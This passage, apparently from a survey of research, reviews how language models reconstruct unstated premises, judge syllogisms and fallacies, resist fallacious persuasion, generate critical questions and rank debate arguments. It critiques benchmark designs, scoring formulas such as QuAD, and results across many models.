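Marking free answers automatically is difficult too. ArgBench uses BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, to compare models' warrants with reference answers. For the bridge, "Cracked piers do not make a bridge unsafe" would probably score high against the correct warrant, because they differ by only a few words. A fair warrant in different words, such as "Damaged supports can give way", could score lower.

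Logic software can check whether the added statements lead to the claim, however they are worded. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) had DeepSeek v3.2 write one, two or three short statements leading from the reason to the claim in items from Habernal and colleagues' dataset. Their software translated the sentences into logical formulas, treated formulas with similar meanings as equal, and tested whether the claim followed.

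| Added to the reason | Claim follows (% of 250 items) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6 |
| The dataset's correct warrant | 29.2 |
| One statement by DeepSeek | 48.0 |
| Two statements by DeepSeek | 49.6 |
| Three statements by DeepSeek | 56.0 |

The human-written warrants barely helped. For example, "Most house cats face enemies" is the right choice between two options, but getting from it to "It should be illegal to declaw your cat" still requires an unstated rule about harming animals. DeepSeek's statements left less of the reasoning unstated. Some of the gain may come from how the software matches text, though, since longer additions give it more phrases that resemble the claim. The software also does not check whether the statements are true or whether the commenter would accept them.

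Ryu and colleagues tried to measure whether models' reconstructions of arguments are both valid and faithful to the writer. They gave models 241 arguments, many of them several paragraphs long, and asked for a list of all the premises, stated and unstated, that lead to the conclusion. A model then translated each reconstruction into formulas, and a logic program checked whether it was valid. A reconstruction is faithful if it keeps the writer's meaning without adding or distorting anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged faithfulness by comparing each reconstruction with one from the researchers' own system, which revises its drafts until they pass checks for validity and faithfulness.

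| Model | Valid (%) | Judged more faithful than the system's version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 51.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 59.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 60.8 | 48.0 |

The percentages in the last column leave out ties, so a model scoring 50 would be level with the system. Reasoning at the highest setting mainly helped GPT-5.2 close logical gaps. It raised the model's validity by 29 points, but its faithfulness to what the writer meant by less than three.

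Validity is easier to achieve, because a model can always add the premise that if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion. Ryu and colleagues tell their system to add such a premise to non-deductive arguments. One argument in their dataset is that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The system first added a general rule about any practices that share this feature. The judge rejected it because it would also cover celibacy, which the writer plainly did not have in mind. The accepted premise is that if the two practices are alike in this respect and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion. This is fairer to the writer, but it doesn't explain why the similarity should matter, which is the point an opponent would attack.

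GPT-5.2 counted about 41% of the premises in the finished reconstructions as unstated. A system that labelled every sentence of these arguments correctly would still miss these premises.

*Premise Recovery in Software Design* (November 2026) compares how well models identify the recorded decisions that a software design decision rests on when the text states the connection and when it doesn't. Two programs that match texts by similarity found about half of the stated premises but only 2 of the 16 implicit ones. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, found about two thirds of the implicit premises in one of its best configurations. It also found an average of 8.3 of the 11 premises that had little wording in common with the decision, while matching by shared words found none. Even so, language models found a smaller share of the implicit premises than of the stated ones in 17 of the 18 configurations.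 The gap was consistent, although with only 16 implicit premises, a single one changes the score by six points.

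## Judging whether the premises support the conclusion

After a model fills the gaps in an argument, it still has to judge whether the reasons are good enough to support the conclusion. How much the reasons need to prove depends on how the argument is worded.

The argument "Any bridge with cracked piers is unsafe, and the old bridge has cracked piers, so the old bridge is unsafe" is deductively valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. In "Inspectors found cracks in the piers, so the old bridge is probably unsafe", the premise gives the conclusion only defeasible support. Learning that the cracks are forty years old and a millimetre deep would weaken the argument, even though the premise would still be true.

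Validity depends on an argument's form, not on whether its statements are true. A valid argument can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, and an invalid argument can have a true one. Researchers use such arguments to test whether a model checks the form or goes by how believable the conclusion is.

### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

Most of these tests use syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 of them from sets of related categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. For each kind, the table shows an example and the percentage that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, classified correctly.

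| Syllogism | Valid | Conclusion true | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | Yes | Yes | 100 | 98.7 |
| All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | Yes | No | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | No | Yes | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | No | No | 98.0 | 100 |

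When it answered directly, the model rejected about four in ten valid arguments with false conclusions and accepted a third of invalid arguments with true conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure this bias as the content effect, the average accuracy lost when judging by believability would give the wrong answer, which was 35 points here. A model that ignored the premises and answered "valid" whenever it believed the conclusion would lose 100 points. Having the model write out its steps cut the loss to about 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, which was trained to reason at length in writing, doing so cut the loss from 21 points to under 2.

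Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the source of the bias inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity just before it answered "valid" and just before it answered "invalid", and took the difference as a direction that represents validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using the model's judgements of single statements. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between validity and two control concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the truth direction while a model was judging an argument could change its verdict on validity, so the overlap is a cause of the bias.

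In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found that both people and models judged syllogisms more accurately when the content agreed with the logic. This bias therefore does not show that models cannot reason, unless it also shows that people cannot.

Writing out reasoning steps helps models overcome content bias only when the steps deal with the argument's form. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that often reached the biased answer even after writing out their steps. One model called an invalid syllogism a classic example of a valid argument, apparently because its conclusion about birds and cows was true.

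### A contest on separating form from belief

In early 2026 SemEval, a yearly series of contests on language understanding, included one on this bias. Teams built systems to judge syllogisms in English. Harder versions used twelve languages, added irrelevant premises, or did both. The syllogisms were worded in a roundabout way. Put simply, the premises of one training example are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. Its conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from them.

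The table shows two teams' results on the plain English version. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a small Qwen model with four billion parameters. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, direct answer | 84.2 | 14.7 |
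| Qwen3 4B, judging logical formulas | 79.2 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3 4B writes the formulas, a theorem prover judges | 95.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, direct answer | 98.4 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash identifies the form, fixed rules judge | 100 | 0 |

Logical notation alone did not help the small model. The formulas still contained names such as "computer" and "tablet", so beliefs about the real things could affect the model's judgement. Accuracy rose only when other software judged the arguments.

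The perfect score came from a system in which the language model never judged an argument. Gemini rewrote each syllogism in a standard form, and a program looked up whether that form was valid. This works because there are only 256 possible forms of syllogism, and the 24 valid ones can be listed. There is no such list for ordinary arguments, such as those about bridges.

Gemini's own content effect of 2.1 is not evidence of bias. SemEval's version of the measure counts accuracy gaps in either direction, so random errors alone push it above zero. Kartáč and colleagues calculated that an unbiased system with accuracy a would on average show an effect of about 200 × √(a(1 − a) ÷ (πN)), where N is the number of syllogisms of each kind. The English test had about 48 of each kind, which gives 2.3 for a system that is right 98% of the time. Only four entries in the English contest had an effect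 too large for random errors to explain.

The contest's ranking penalised this noise heavily. The organisers divided accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so a 98% accurate system with no bias scores about 45 because of this noise, while a perfect system scores 100. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which of the best systems reasoned best.

Gemini's accuracy fell to 87.0% when the text contained irrelevant premises in several languages. Muhamad and colleagues found that it often picked out sentences that were on topic but played no part in the argument.

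A model can also give the right verdict with a wrong explanation. *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure*, a 2026 study, tests whether GPT-5 can decide if the statements in each of the 256 forms can all be true together, and draw a diagram if they can. The study relies on the fact that an argument is valid exactly when its premises cannot be true together with the denial of its conclusion. When the statements used ordinary words, GPT-5 decided 255 forms correctly but gave a wrong explanation for 16 of them. The smaller GPT-5-nano decided 250 correctly but gave a wrong explanation for 90 of them.

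### Naming a fallacy

In most bad arguments in newspapers and debates, the writer or speaker relies on the wrong expert, attacks a person instead of a claim, or generalises from two cases, rather than making a mistake in a syllogism. Many tests of fallacy detection require a model to identify the type of fallacy in such an argument.

Singh and colleagues found that the standard tests contain hardly any sound arguments with the same pattern as a fallacy, so a model can score well by recognising the pattern without judging the argument.

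Two methods of improving the scores suggest how much of the task is pattern matching. In *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), language models extract typical patterns from LOGIC, a dataset of short, simple fallacious sentences, and use those patterns to classify fallacies. *Follow My Lead* (2025) breaks the definition of each fallacy into yes-or-no steps, which raised the scores of models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such steps can differ in how much judgement they require. The wording is enough to tell whether an argument cites a person, but deciding whether that person is an expert on the subject takes knowledge of the world.

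A better design pairs each fallacy with a sound argument in similar words and gives credit only when the model judges both correctly. A program that flagged every appeal to an authority would judge half of the single arguments correctly but none of the pairs. Singh and colleagues came close to this design with their sound counterparts to fallacious news comments, and Niven and Kao's mirrored items applied the same idea to warrants.

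### Being talked out of a right answer

Another way to test a model's judgement is to use a fallacy on it and see whether its position changes. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (2023), Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues had one model try to persuade another to accept 200 claims on disputed topics, such as whether declawing cats should be illegal, in debates of up to ten rounds. In one condition the persuader argued logically, and in another a helper model rewrote its replies to include fallacies.

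GPT-3.5 yielded to the fallacious arguments 41% more often than to the logical ones, and GPT-4 did so 69% more often. These are relative increases. If GPT-4 had yielded to 10 of every 100 logical arguments, it would have yielded to about 17 of every 100 fallacious ones.

The experiment shows that the 2023 models were easy to sway, but not that bad logic was the cause. The claims had no agreed right answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily an error. The helper's instructions also listed false information among the fallacies it could use, and even a careful reasoner who could not look anything up might be persuaded by an invented fact.

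Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, used 1,952 factual questions so that each would have a right answer. They first asked a model the question and continued only if it answered correctly. Next they stated a false answer with no argument, and dropped the question if the model accepted that answer. Finally they gave the model up to three arguments for the false answer, all using the same type of fallacy, and repeated the question after each. One argument was that silicon must be the most common element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide.

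The table covers one of the four question sets and gives the percentage of the remaining questions on which a model never switched to the false answer.

| Model | Appeal to authority | Equivocation | Straw man | Average of ten types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.5 | 48.9 | 36.9 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4 | 39.2 | 65.3 | 61.5 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.2 | 14.9 | 21.7 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.1 | 19.3 | 46.3 | 69.6 |
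| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0 | 92.2 | 86.5 | 90.4 |

Equivocation means using one word in two senses, and a straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's view. Larger models resisted better. Across all four sets of questions, the Llama models' average rose from 59.8 with 8 billion parameters to 77.2 with 405 billion. But a high average could hide a serious weakness, such as Llama 405B's score of 19.3 against equivocation. These models all date from 2024 or earlier.

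Invented facts are still a problem in this test, because Shen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 forge evidence for each false answer and gave it to the programs that wrote the arguments. Stating the false answer alone beforehand shows that a model can resist a bare assertion, but not that it can resist one backed by fake evidence. A further condition using arguments that reasoned correctly from the same forged evidence would have separated trust in false premises from failure to notice a bad inference.

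### Asking critical questions

Judging defeasible arguments takes a different skill: working out what would defeat them. Argumentation theorists have catalogued common patterns of argument, called schemes, and given each a list of critical questions, like the ones about expert opinion that applied to the engineer's reply. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives an example of an argument from analogy, in which someone who came to no harm without sunscreen yesterday tells a friend not to bother with it today. A critic should ask whether today's weather will be similar and whether the two people have similar skin.

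*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest in which thirteen teams built systems to write three critical questions about each of 34 texts, most of them from political debates, a BBC radio programme and online discussions. Journalists and fact-checkers had already labelled a list of questions about each text as useful, unhelpful or invalid. A question is useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text, and invalid if, for example, it would fit any text or only tests reading comprehension. A program gave each new question the label of the most similar question on the list, and the organisers labelled by hand any question without a close match. Each useful question earned a third of a point.

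A team from the research institute ELLIS Alicante won with 69 useful questions out of 102 (67.6%). The runner-up had 64, and the better of the organisers' two baselines had 54. In the winning system, GPT-4o wrote eight questions for each text, half of them based on schemes, and then chose the best three. Automatic scoring had given the winner 50.0% and put the runner-up first, because many of the winner's useful questions were not on the list.

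Models can achieve some of this success with little grasp of the argument. Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested eleven models without any tuning, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 56.7% useful questions. It often asked what evidence supports a particular claim, changing only the claim. Anyone who can find a claim can write such a question, so the harder part is picking a weak claim. The researchers credit Claude with doing this better than the Qwen models, which used similar templates.

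Models were much worse at judging which questions were useful. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri had three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, label questions without a reference list, none reached a kappa above 0.1 with the human labels, while the human annotators reached 0.54 with each other. Many systems also confused who was making the argument. In a text where a debate moderator challenges Donald Trump, they wrote questions that challenged Trump as well, although the task was to challenge the moderator's argument.

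These figures come from models released by early 2025 and may be too low. One team found that models trained to reason at length did not write a higher share of useful questions than general models, but wrote far more questions that matched nothing on the list. Nobody checked by hand how many of those were good.

### A proof that a computer checked

Mathematics provides a much stronger test of reasoning. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Lean is a language for proofs in which a computer accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps and the axioms. Anthropic's technical report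 adds that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics or Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

Word cues cannot explain this result, because a step that only resembles a valid one fails the check, and belief in the theorem doesn't help to prove it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard confirmed that the proof relies on "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". A system that can produce such a proof can find premises that entail a conclusion, and do so thousands of times in a row, however it works internally.

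Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so Claude did not have to discover a proof from scratch. But published proofs are full of enthymemes, because mathematicians leave out whatever they expect their readers to supply. Claude had to fill all of those gaps for Lean to accept the proof. Lean could not check whether each intermediate statement meant what it should. Claude's agents checked one another's statements for this, which is perhaps the closest the project came to interpreting what a writer meant.

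### From proofs to everyday arguments

Everyday arguments and proofs both leave steps out. When a model fills in a missing step of a proof, the proof checker Lean can immediately detect an error. But if someone argues that a bridge should be closed because its piers are cracked, no program can check whether cracked piers make the bridge unsafe, or whether the speaker was assuming that they do. Any valid step will do in a proof, whereas a step added to the speaker's argument should also be one the speaker would accept. An engineer's report could later undermine even a good case for closing the bridge, but a proof is finished once Lean accepts it.

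Ryu and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2's reconstructions of arguments were valid much more often but hardly more faithful to the writer.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues tested whether strength in formal logic carries over to everyday reasoning. They wrote 200 short inferences in ten patterns and asked models whether the conclusion followed. In some patterns, formal logic and ordinary judgement disagree. Standard logic allows the step from "The council must close the bridge" to "The council must close the bridge or blow it up", which few people would accept. It also allows "The bridge is not red, so if it is red, the council must close it", because it counts an if-sentence as true whenever the part after "if" is false. In other patterns, people accept an inference that standard logic does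 not, such as from "You may have cake or fruit" to "You may have cake".

Four open models trained to reason at length, including gpt-oss-120b, were nearly perfect where logic and ordinary judgement agreed, and usually gave the logical answer where the two differed. They almost never gave the everyday answer on the pattern with the red bridge. Some models without that training, when told to write out their steps, gave the everyday answer more often.

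The formal answers are not wrong by the rules of logic, and the basic instruction did not say which standard to use. The results were more informative when Ozeki and colleagues specified one. When told to use strict formal logic, nearly every model gave answers that matched it. Telling the models to go by what people would naturally infer worked only in part, and the two gpt-oss models still agreed with formal logic about as often as with ordinary judgement.

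This is evidence that training in formal reasoning can leave a model worse at some everyday inferences, but the everyday answers come from the literature in logic and linguistics, not from a survey of ordinary people. Ozeki and colleagues also deliberately left out inferences that depend on knowledge of the world, so the test gives little evidence of whether a model would know what cracked piers mean for a bridge.

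Other results suggest that some skill at proof carries over to judging everyday arguments. Reasoning in writing helped Qwen models set aside their beliefs about dogs and cats, and judging an argument about a bridge also requires separating what follows from the premises from what one already believes. None of the tests of fallacies, critical questions or everyday inference described here included the Claude system that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so the weaker results belong to weaker models. Testing that system on matched pairs of sound and fallacious arguments would directly measure how much its skill at proof helps.

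## Working out which side of a debate holds up

Tests of fallacies and critical questions deal with one argument at a time. In a debate, people also reply to objections, so whether an argument holds up depends on how well the objections to it stand up to those replies. Suppose an inspector points out that the engineer in the bridge passage has seen only photographs of the piers. This weakens the engineer's objection and makes the case for closing the bridge stronger again, although nobody has said anything new about the piers themselves.

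Computer scientists have written formal rules for working out which side of a debate holds up. A researcher can apply the rules to a debate, ask a language model to judge the same debate and measure how far the two results agree. Other researchers compare a model's judgements with those of human readers, or count how many people the model persuades. Models do much better on some of these measures than on others.

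### Which arguments survive

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed drawing a debate as a graph in which each point is a whole argument and each arrow is an attack by one argument on another. The graph does not record what the arguments are about. The simplest way to decide which arguments to accept is to go over the graph repeatedly, applying two rules. An argument is accepted if it has no attackers or if all its attackers have been ruled out. An argument is ruled out if an accepted argument attacks it.

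In the bridge debate, nothing attacks the inspector's remark about the photographs, so we accept it, and it rules out the engineer's reply. The argument for closing the bridge then has no attackers left, so we accept that too. Theorists call this recovery "reinstatement".

If the inspector and the engineer simply contradict each other, each argument attacks the other, so neither rule ever applies and both arguments stay undecided. This cautious procedure is called grounded semantics, where "semantics" means a method for working out which arguments to accept. Other semantics list the consistent positions a person could hold, here one that sides with the inspector and one that sides with the engineer. *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), a technical report, compared six semantics with people's judgements of arguments in ordinary language. Grounded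 semantics and a more complicated method called CF2 predicted the judgements best.

### Grading arguments by their neighbours

If arguments can only be accepted or rejected, there is no way to represent one that a reply has weakened but not defeated. Graded semantics instead give each argument a number. In Quantitative Argumentation Debate (QuAD), every argument starts with a weight w between 0 and 1, which is then adjusted for the arguments that attack and support it. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) used QuAD as the answer key for a test of language models.

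| What points at the argument | Its final strength |
|---|---|
| Nothing | w |
| Only attackers | w × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … |
| Only supporters | 1 − (1 − w) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … |
| Attackers and supporters | The average of the attackers-only and supporters-only results |

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the final strengths of the attackers, and s₁, s₂ and so on are those of the supporters. A strong attacker therefore lowers the strength of its target more than an attacker that other arguments have already weakened. The calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the main claim, so the graph cannot contain a loop.

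Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument a starting weight of 0.5. With that weight, the bridge passage works out as follows.

| Sentence | What points at it | Calculation | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. The cracks are in the plaster | Nothing | | 0.5 |
| 2. The piers are cracked | Attack from 4 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) | 0.25 |
| 1. Close the bridge | Support from 2 | 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) | 0.625 |

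Without the engineer's reply, sentence 2 would keep its 0.5 and sentence 1 would reach 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. The inspector's remark about the photographs would cut the reply to 0.25, raising sentence 2 to 0.375 and sentence 1 to 0.6875. QuAD thus restores only part of what the reply took away, whereas grounded semantics restores all of it.

The last row of the formula applies when a claim has both an attack and a support. Suppose a resident objects to sentence 1 by adding that the bridge is the only road to the hospital. With the attack alone, sentence 1 would score 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and with the support alone, it would score 0.625 as before. The average is 0.4375, which is below the claim's starting weight of 0.5.

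These numbers are not probabilities. Sentence 1 ends above 0.5 even though the only reason given for it is in serious doubt, because in QuAD a supporter never lowers a claim's score. Sentence 3, about the green paint, has no links, so it keeps its starting score of 0.5 and outranks the sentence about the cracks.

The scores also depend on identifying the links correctly. If a model recorded the engineer as attacking sentence 1 instead of sentence 2, all four sentences would score exactly 0.5 and could not be ranked.

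### Ranking arguments from the text alone

Sanayei and colleagues gave four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) the arguments from 22 debates, numbered in their original order, and asked them to rank each debate's arguments from strongest to weakest. Nineteen of the debates came from websites that collect arguments for and against disputed proposals, mainly DebatePedia, and averaged 13 arguments each. The other three were the acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments.

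Human annotators had already marked which arguments support or attack others. The researchers applied QuAD to those links to get a reference ranking, which the models never saw. They compared the models' rankings with this one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

The table gives the average across the four models. When a prompt asked for written steps, the models also had to list every link they found, and the table includes the F1 score for those links. A link counts as correct only if both ends and the type (support or attack) match the annotators' version.

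| Prompt | DebatePedia, ranking | DebatePedia, links | *Twelve Angry Men*, ranking | *Twelve Angry Men*, links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.11 | | 0.11 | |
| One solved example | 0.26 | | 0.24 | |
| Three solved examples | 0.29 | | 0.24 | |
| Written steps, no examples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Written steps, one example | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Written steps, three examples | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

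With a plain instruction, the models' rankings barely correlated with QuAD's. The best prompt raised the correlation to 0.46 on DebatePedia, a moderate match that still leaves many pairs of arguments in the wrong order.

With the best prompt, the average correlation was 0.43 on the play's short third act but 0.33 and 0.28 on the two long ones. Sanayei and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to the acts' length. This is plausible because the correlation on the short act was about the same as on the short DebatePedia debates, but three acts of one play are little evidence.

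The researchers also shuffled the arguments while keeping every link intact, and gave the shuffled debates to Llama 3 70B. With the best prompt, its correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play and from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia. They conclude that the model relied on the flow of the conversation more than on the links. A person reading a shuffled jury scene would also lose track of who was answering whom, so the drop on the play partly reflects how much harder the text had become. The drop on DebatePedia was smaller than the variation between shuffles.

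DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, matched the strongest of the other four models on the play but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia, where it often broke the required answer format. Part of its low score may therefore come from formatting errors, which also lowered GPT-4's scores when it had to fill in a matrix.

### Better links without better rankings

Sanayei and colleagues note that the prompts that most improved the links also gave the best rankings, and they suggest that capturing the structure of a debate helps a model rank it. The averages support this only in part. On DebatePedia, adding one solved example to the written steps raised the score for links from 0.31 to 0.54 but did not change the ranking. The same happened on the play.

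The separation is clearer in the DebatePedia results of individual models, all with written steps.

| Model | Solved examples | Links (F1) | Ranking (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Command R+ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Command R+ | 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Command R+ | 3 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
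| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o found the links equally well with one example and with three, but its ranking score rose by 0.21 with three. Claude 3 Sonnet's link score also stayed steady, at about 0.72, while its ranking score rose from 0.29 to 0.43. Command R+ produced its best ranking when its list of links was almost entirely wrong, although some of those lists may have scored badly because of their format.

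If ranking depended only on the links, GPT-4o, with its score of 0.74, should have ranked the arguments better than it did. When every weight starts at 0.5, most of QuAD's order follows from a simple rule: arguments with only supporters score above 0.5, unanswered arguments stay at 0.5, and arguments with only attackers fall below it. A model that knew the links and this rule could rank most of a debate without arithmetic.

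The plain prompt asked for a ranking by logical strength and by the attacks and supports between arguments, but it did not state the rule. The three solved examples covered a debate with mostly attacks, one with mostly supports and one with a balance of the two, so they probably taught the models how the answer key works. This would explain why ranking scores rose when link scores did not. A low score with the plain prompt does not show that a model cannot weigh arguments, because the model had to guess which method the researchers had in mind.

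### Whether QuAD is the right standard

Sanayei and colleagues work through one DebatePedia debate, on whether police should give drivers random breath tests. It has eight arguments.

| Argument | Links to it | QuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Many countries have tested at random with no real fall in drink-driving | One support | 0.75 |
| Four arguments that nobody answered | None | 0.5 each |
| Main claim: random tests deter drink-driving | Three supports, one attack | 0.49 |
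| States with checkpoints had 20% fewer alcohol-related crashes | One attack | 0.25 |
| Random tests work better than the alternatives | One attack | 0.25 |

The finding about crashes ranks joint last because it is attacked by the argument that habitual heavy drinkers ignore such tests. Even if that argument is true, crashes could still have fallen by 20%, and a reader who judged the arguments by their content might well put the finding near the top. With equal starting weights, QuAD ranks arguments only by the links between them. A model that followed the instruction to consider logical strength would therefore lose marks.

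The four-way tie is a smaller problem. The models had to list arguments one per line, so they could not express a tie. If tied arguments share an average rank, the best possible list for this debate would still correlate at 0.93 with QuAD's ranking. Ties therefore do not explain scores of 0.11 or 0.46.

A QuAD graph has no natural place for an undercutting attack such as "Cracks this fine do not weaken a pier", because its arrows point at arguments and not at the step from one argument to the next. The claim's score is 0.625 if the attack is drawn against sentence 2 and 0.5 if it is drawn against sentence 1.

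*Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (2016), by QuAD's developers Rago, Toni and colleagues, shows that a single, very weak supporter can make a claim's score jump. A claim with a starting weight of 0.5 and an attacker of strength 1 scores 0. Adding a supporter of strength 0.01 raises the score to about 0.25, because the formula then averages two results instead of using one. The paper's revised version, DF-QuAD, combines the supporters' strengths into one value and the attackers' into another, then compares the two.

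Using the formula given in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), DF-QuAD would raise the claim's score in this example only to 0.005. The choice between QuAD and DF-QuAD matters little for the two debates worked through here. Both give the bridge passage the same scores, and DF-QuAD lowers the score of the main claim about breath tests from 0.492 to 0.484 without changing the order.

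Sanayei and colleagues defend their choice by saying that equal weights keep outside opinions out of the test, and that QuAD rests on principles that closely match human judgement. For the second claim they cite *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022). The experiment in that paper tested four general principles, not QuAD itself, on small graphs that contained only attacks, and the results were mixed.

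The participants, 98 master's students in Belgrade, rated short arguments from very weak to very strong. Some saw only the text and others also saw the graph. Under the principle of anonymity, the ratings should depend only on the pattern of attacks. In one task, two historians contradict each other about a painter's wife, and both contradict a man called Roger. In another, two detectives contradict each other about a murder weapon, and both contradict the suspect's son. Both tasks have the same pattern of attacks, so corresponding arguments should get the same ratings.

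Across five such pairs, 7% to 49% of the students who saw only the text gave matching ratings, compared with 49% to 74% of those who saw the graph. QuAD with equal weights always satisfies anonymity, and the language models saw only text, so a model that judged arguments exactly as the text-only students did would probably have scored poorly against QuAD.

*Human compliance with computational argumentation principles*, a follow-up, confirmed that graphs help but found no benefit for newly added principles, including a simple form of reinstatement. People who were not given a graph did better when they had to draw one. Language models similarly did better when they had to list the links before ranking.

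Sanayei and colleagues report no human rankings of their debates, so nobody knows how well people would have matched QuAD's rankings. Their results are best read as a measure of how closely 2024 models reproduced one formal method of weighing arguments.

A graph score could still be useful if it predicted which arguments persuade people. Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026), in *Have You Been Convinced?*, tested this on 500 discussions from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any change of mind. Half the discussions ended with such a mark. Language models split each discussion into statements and linked them, and a program then used a graded scoring rule similar to QuAD to estimate whether the opening opinion had lost strength.

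The best version had an F1 of 0.57 and an AUC of 0.56. AUC is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen discussion that changed the poster's mind higher than a randomly chosen one that did not, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.50. Two open language models that judged the discussions directly, Qwen3.6 27B and gpt-oss-20b, did no better than chance.

Bhargava and colleagues trace many of the failures to discussions with mostly supporting links and to long chains, in which an attack weakens before it reaches the opening opinion. In the bridge passage, for example, the engineer's reply takes 0.25 off sentence 2 under QuAD but only 0.125 off sentence 1. Language models also drew the links, so some of the failures may come from badly drawn graphs. Even a perfect graph might not predict persuasion, because people can be persuaded by an argument they should reject.

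### Winning by the rules and winning over readers

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, compared formal wins with readers' opinions of the same debaters. Their platform, PERSUASIO, allows debaters six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking a question, conceding and retracting. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is taking part, the debate is a draw.

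The 22 debaters were 13 computer science students and nine language model set-ups. Three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) each debated in three forms: alone, as a team of agents that drafted and selected sentences, and as a team that could also look up examples from past political debates. The debaters held 192 debates on government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Of these, 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between two people.

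More than 3,000 British readers then compared pairs of debaters by reading four-turn excerpts, and made 9,702 judgements of who was more persuasive. The researchers used the same statistical model to rank the debaters twice, once by wins and once by the readers' judgements. The model gives each debater a single strength score and uses two debaters' scores to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

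| Debater | Rank with readers | Rank by formal wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with examples | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, team with examples | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, alone | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, team | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, team | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, team with examples | 6 | 5 |
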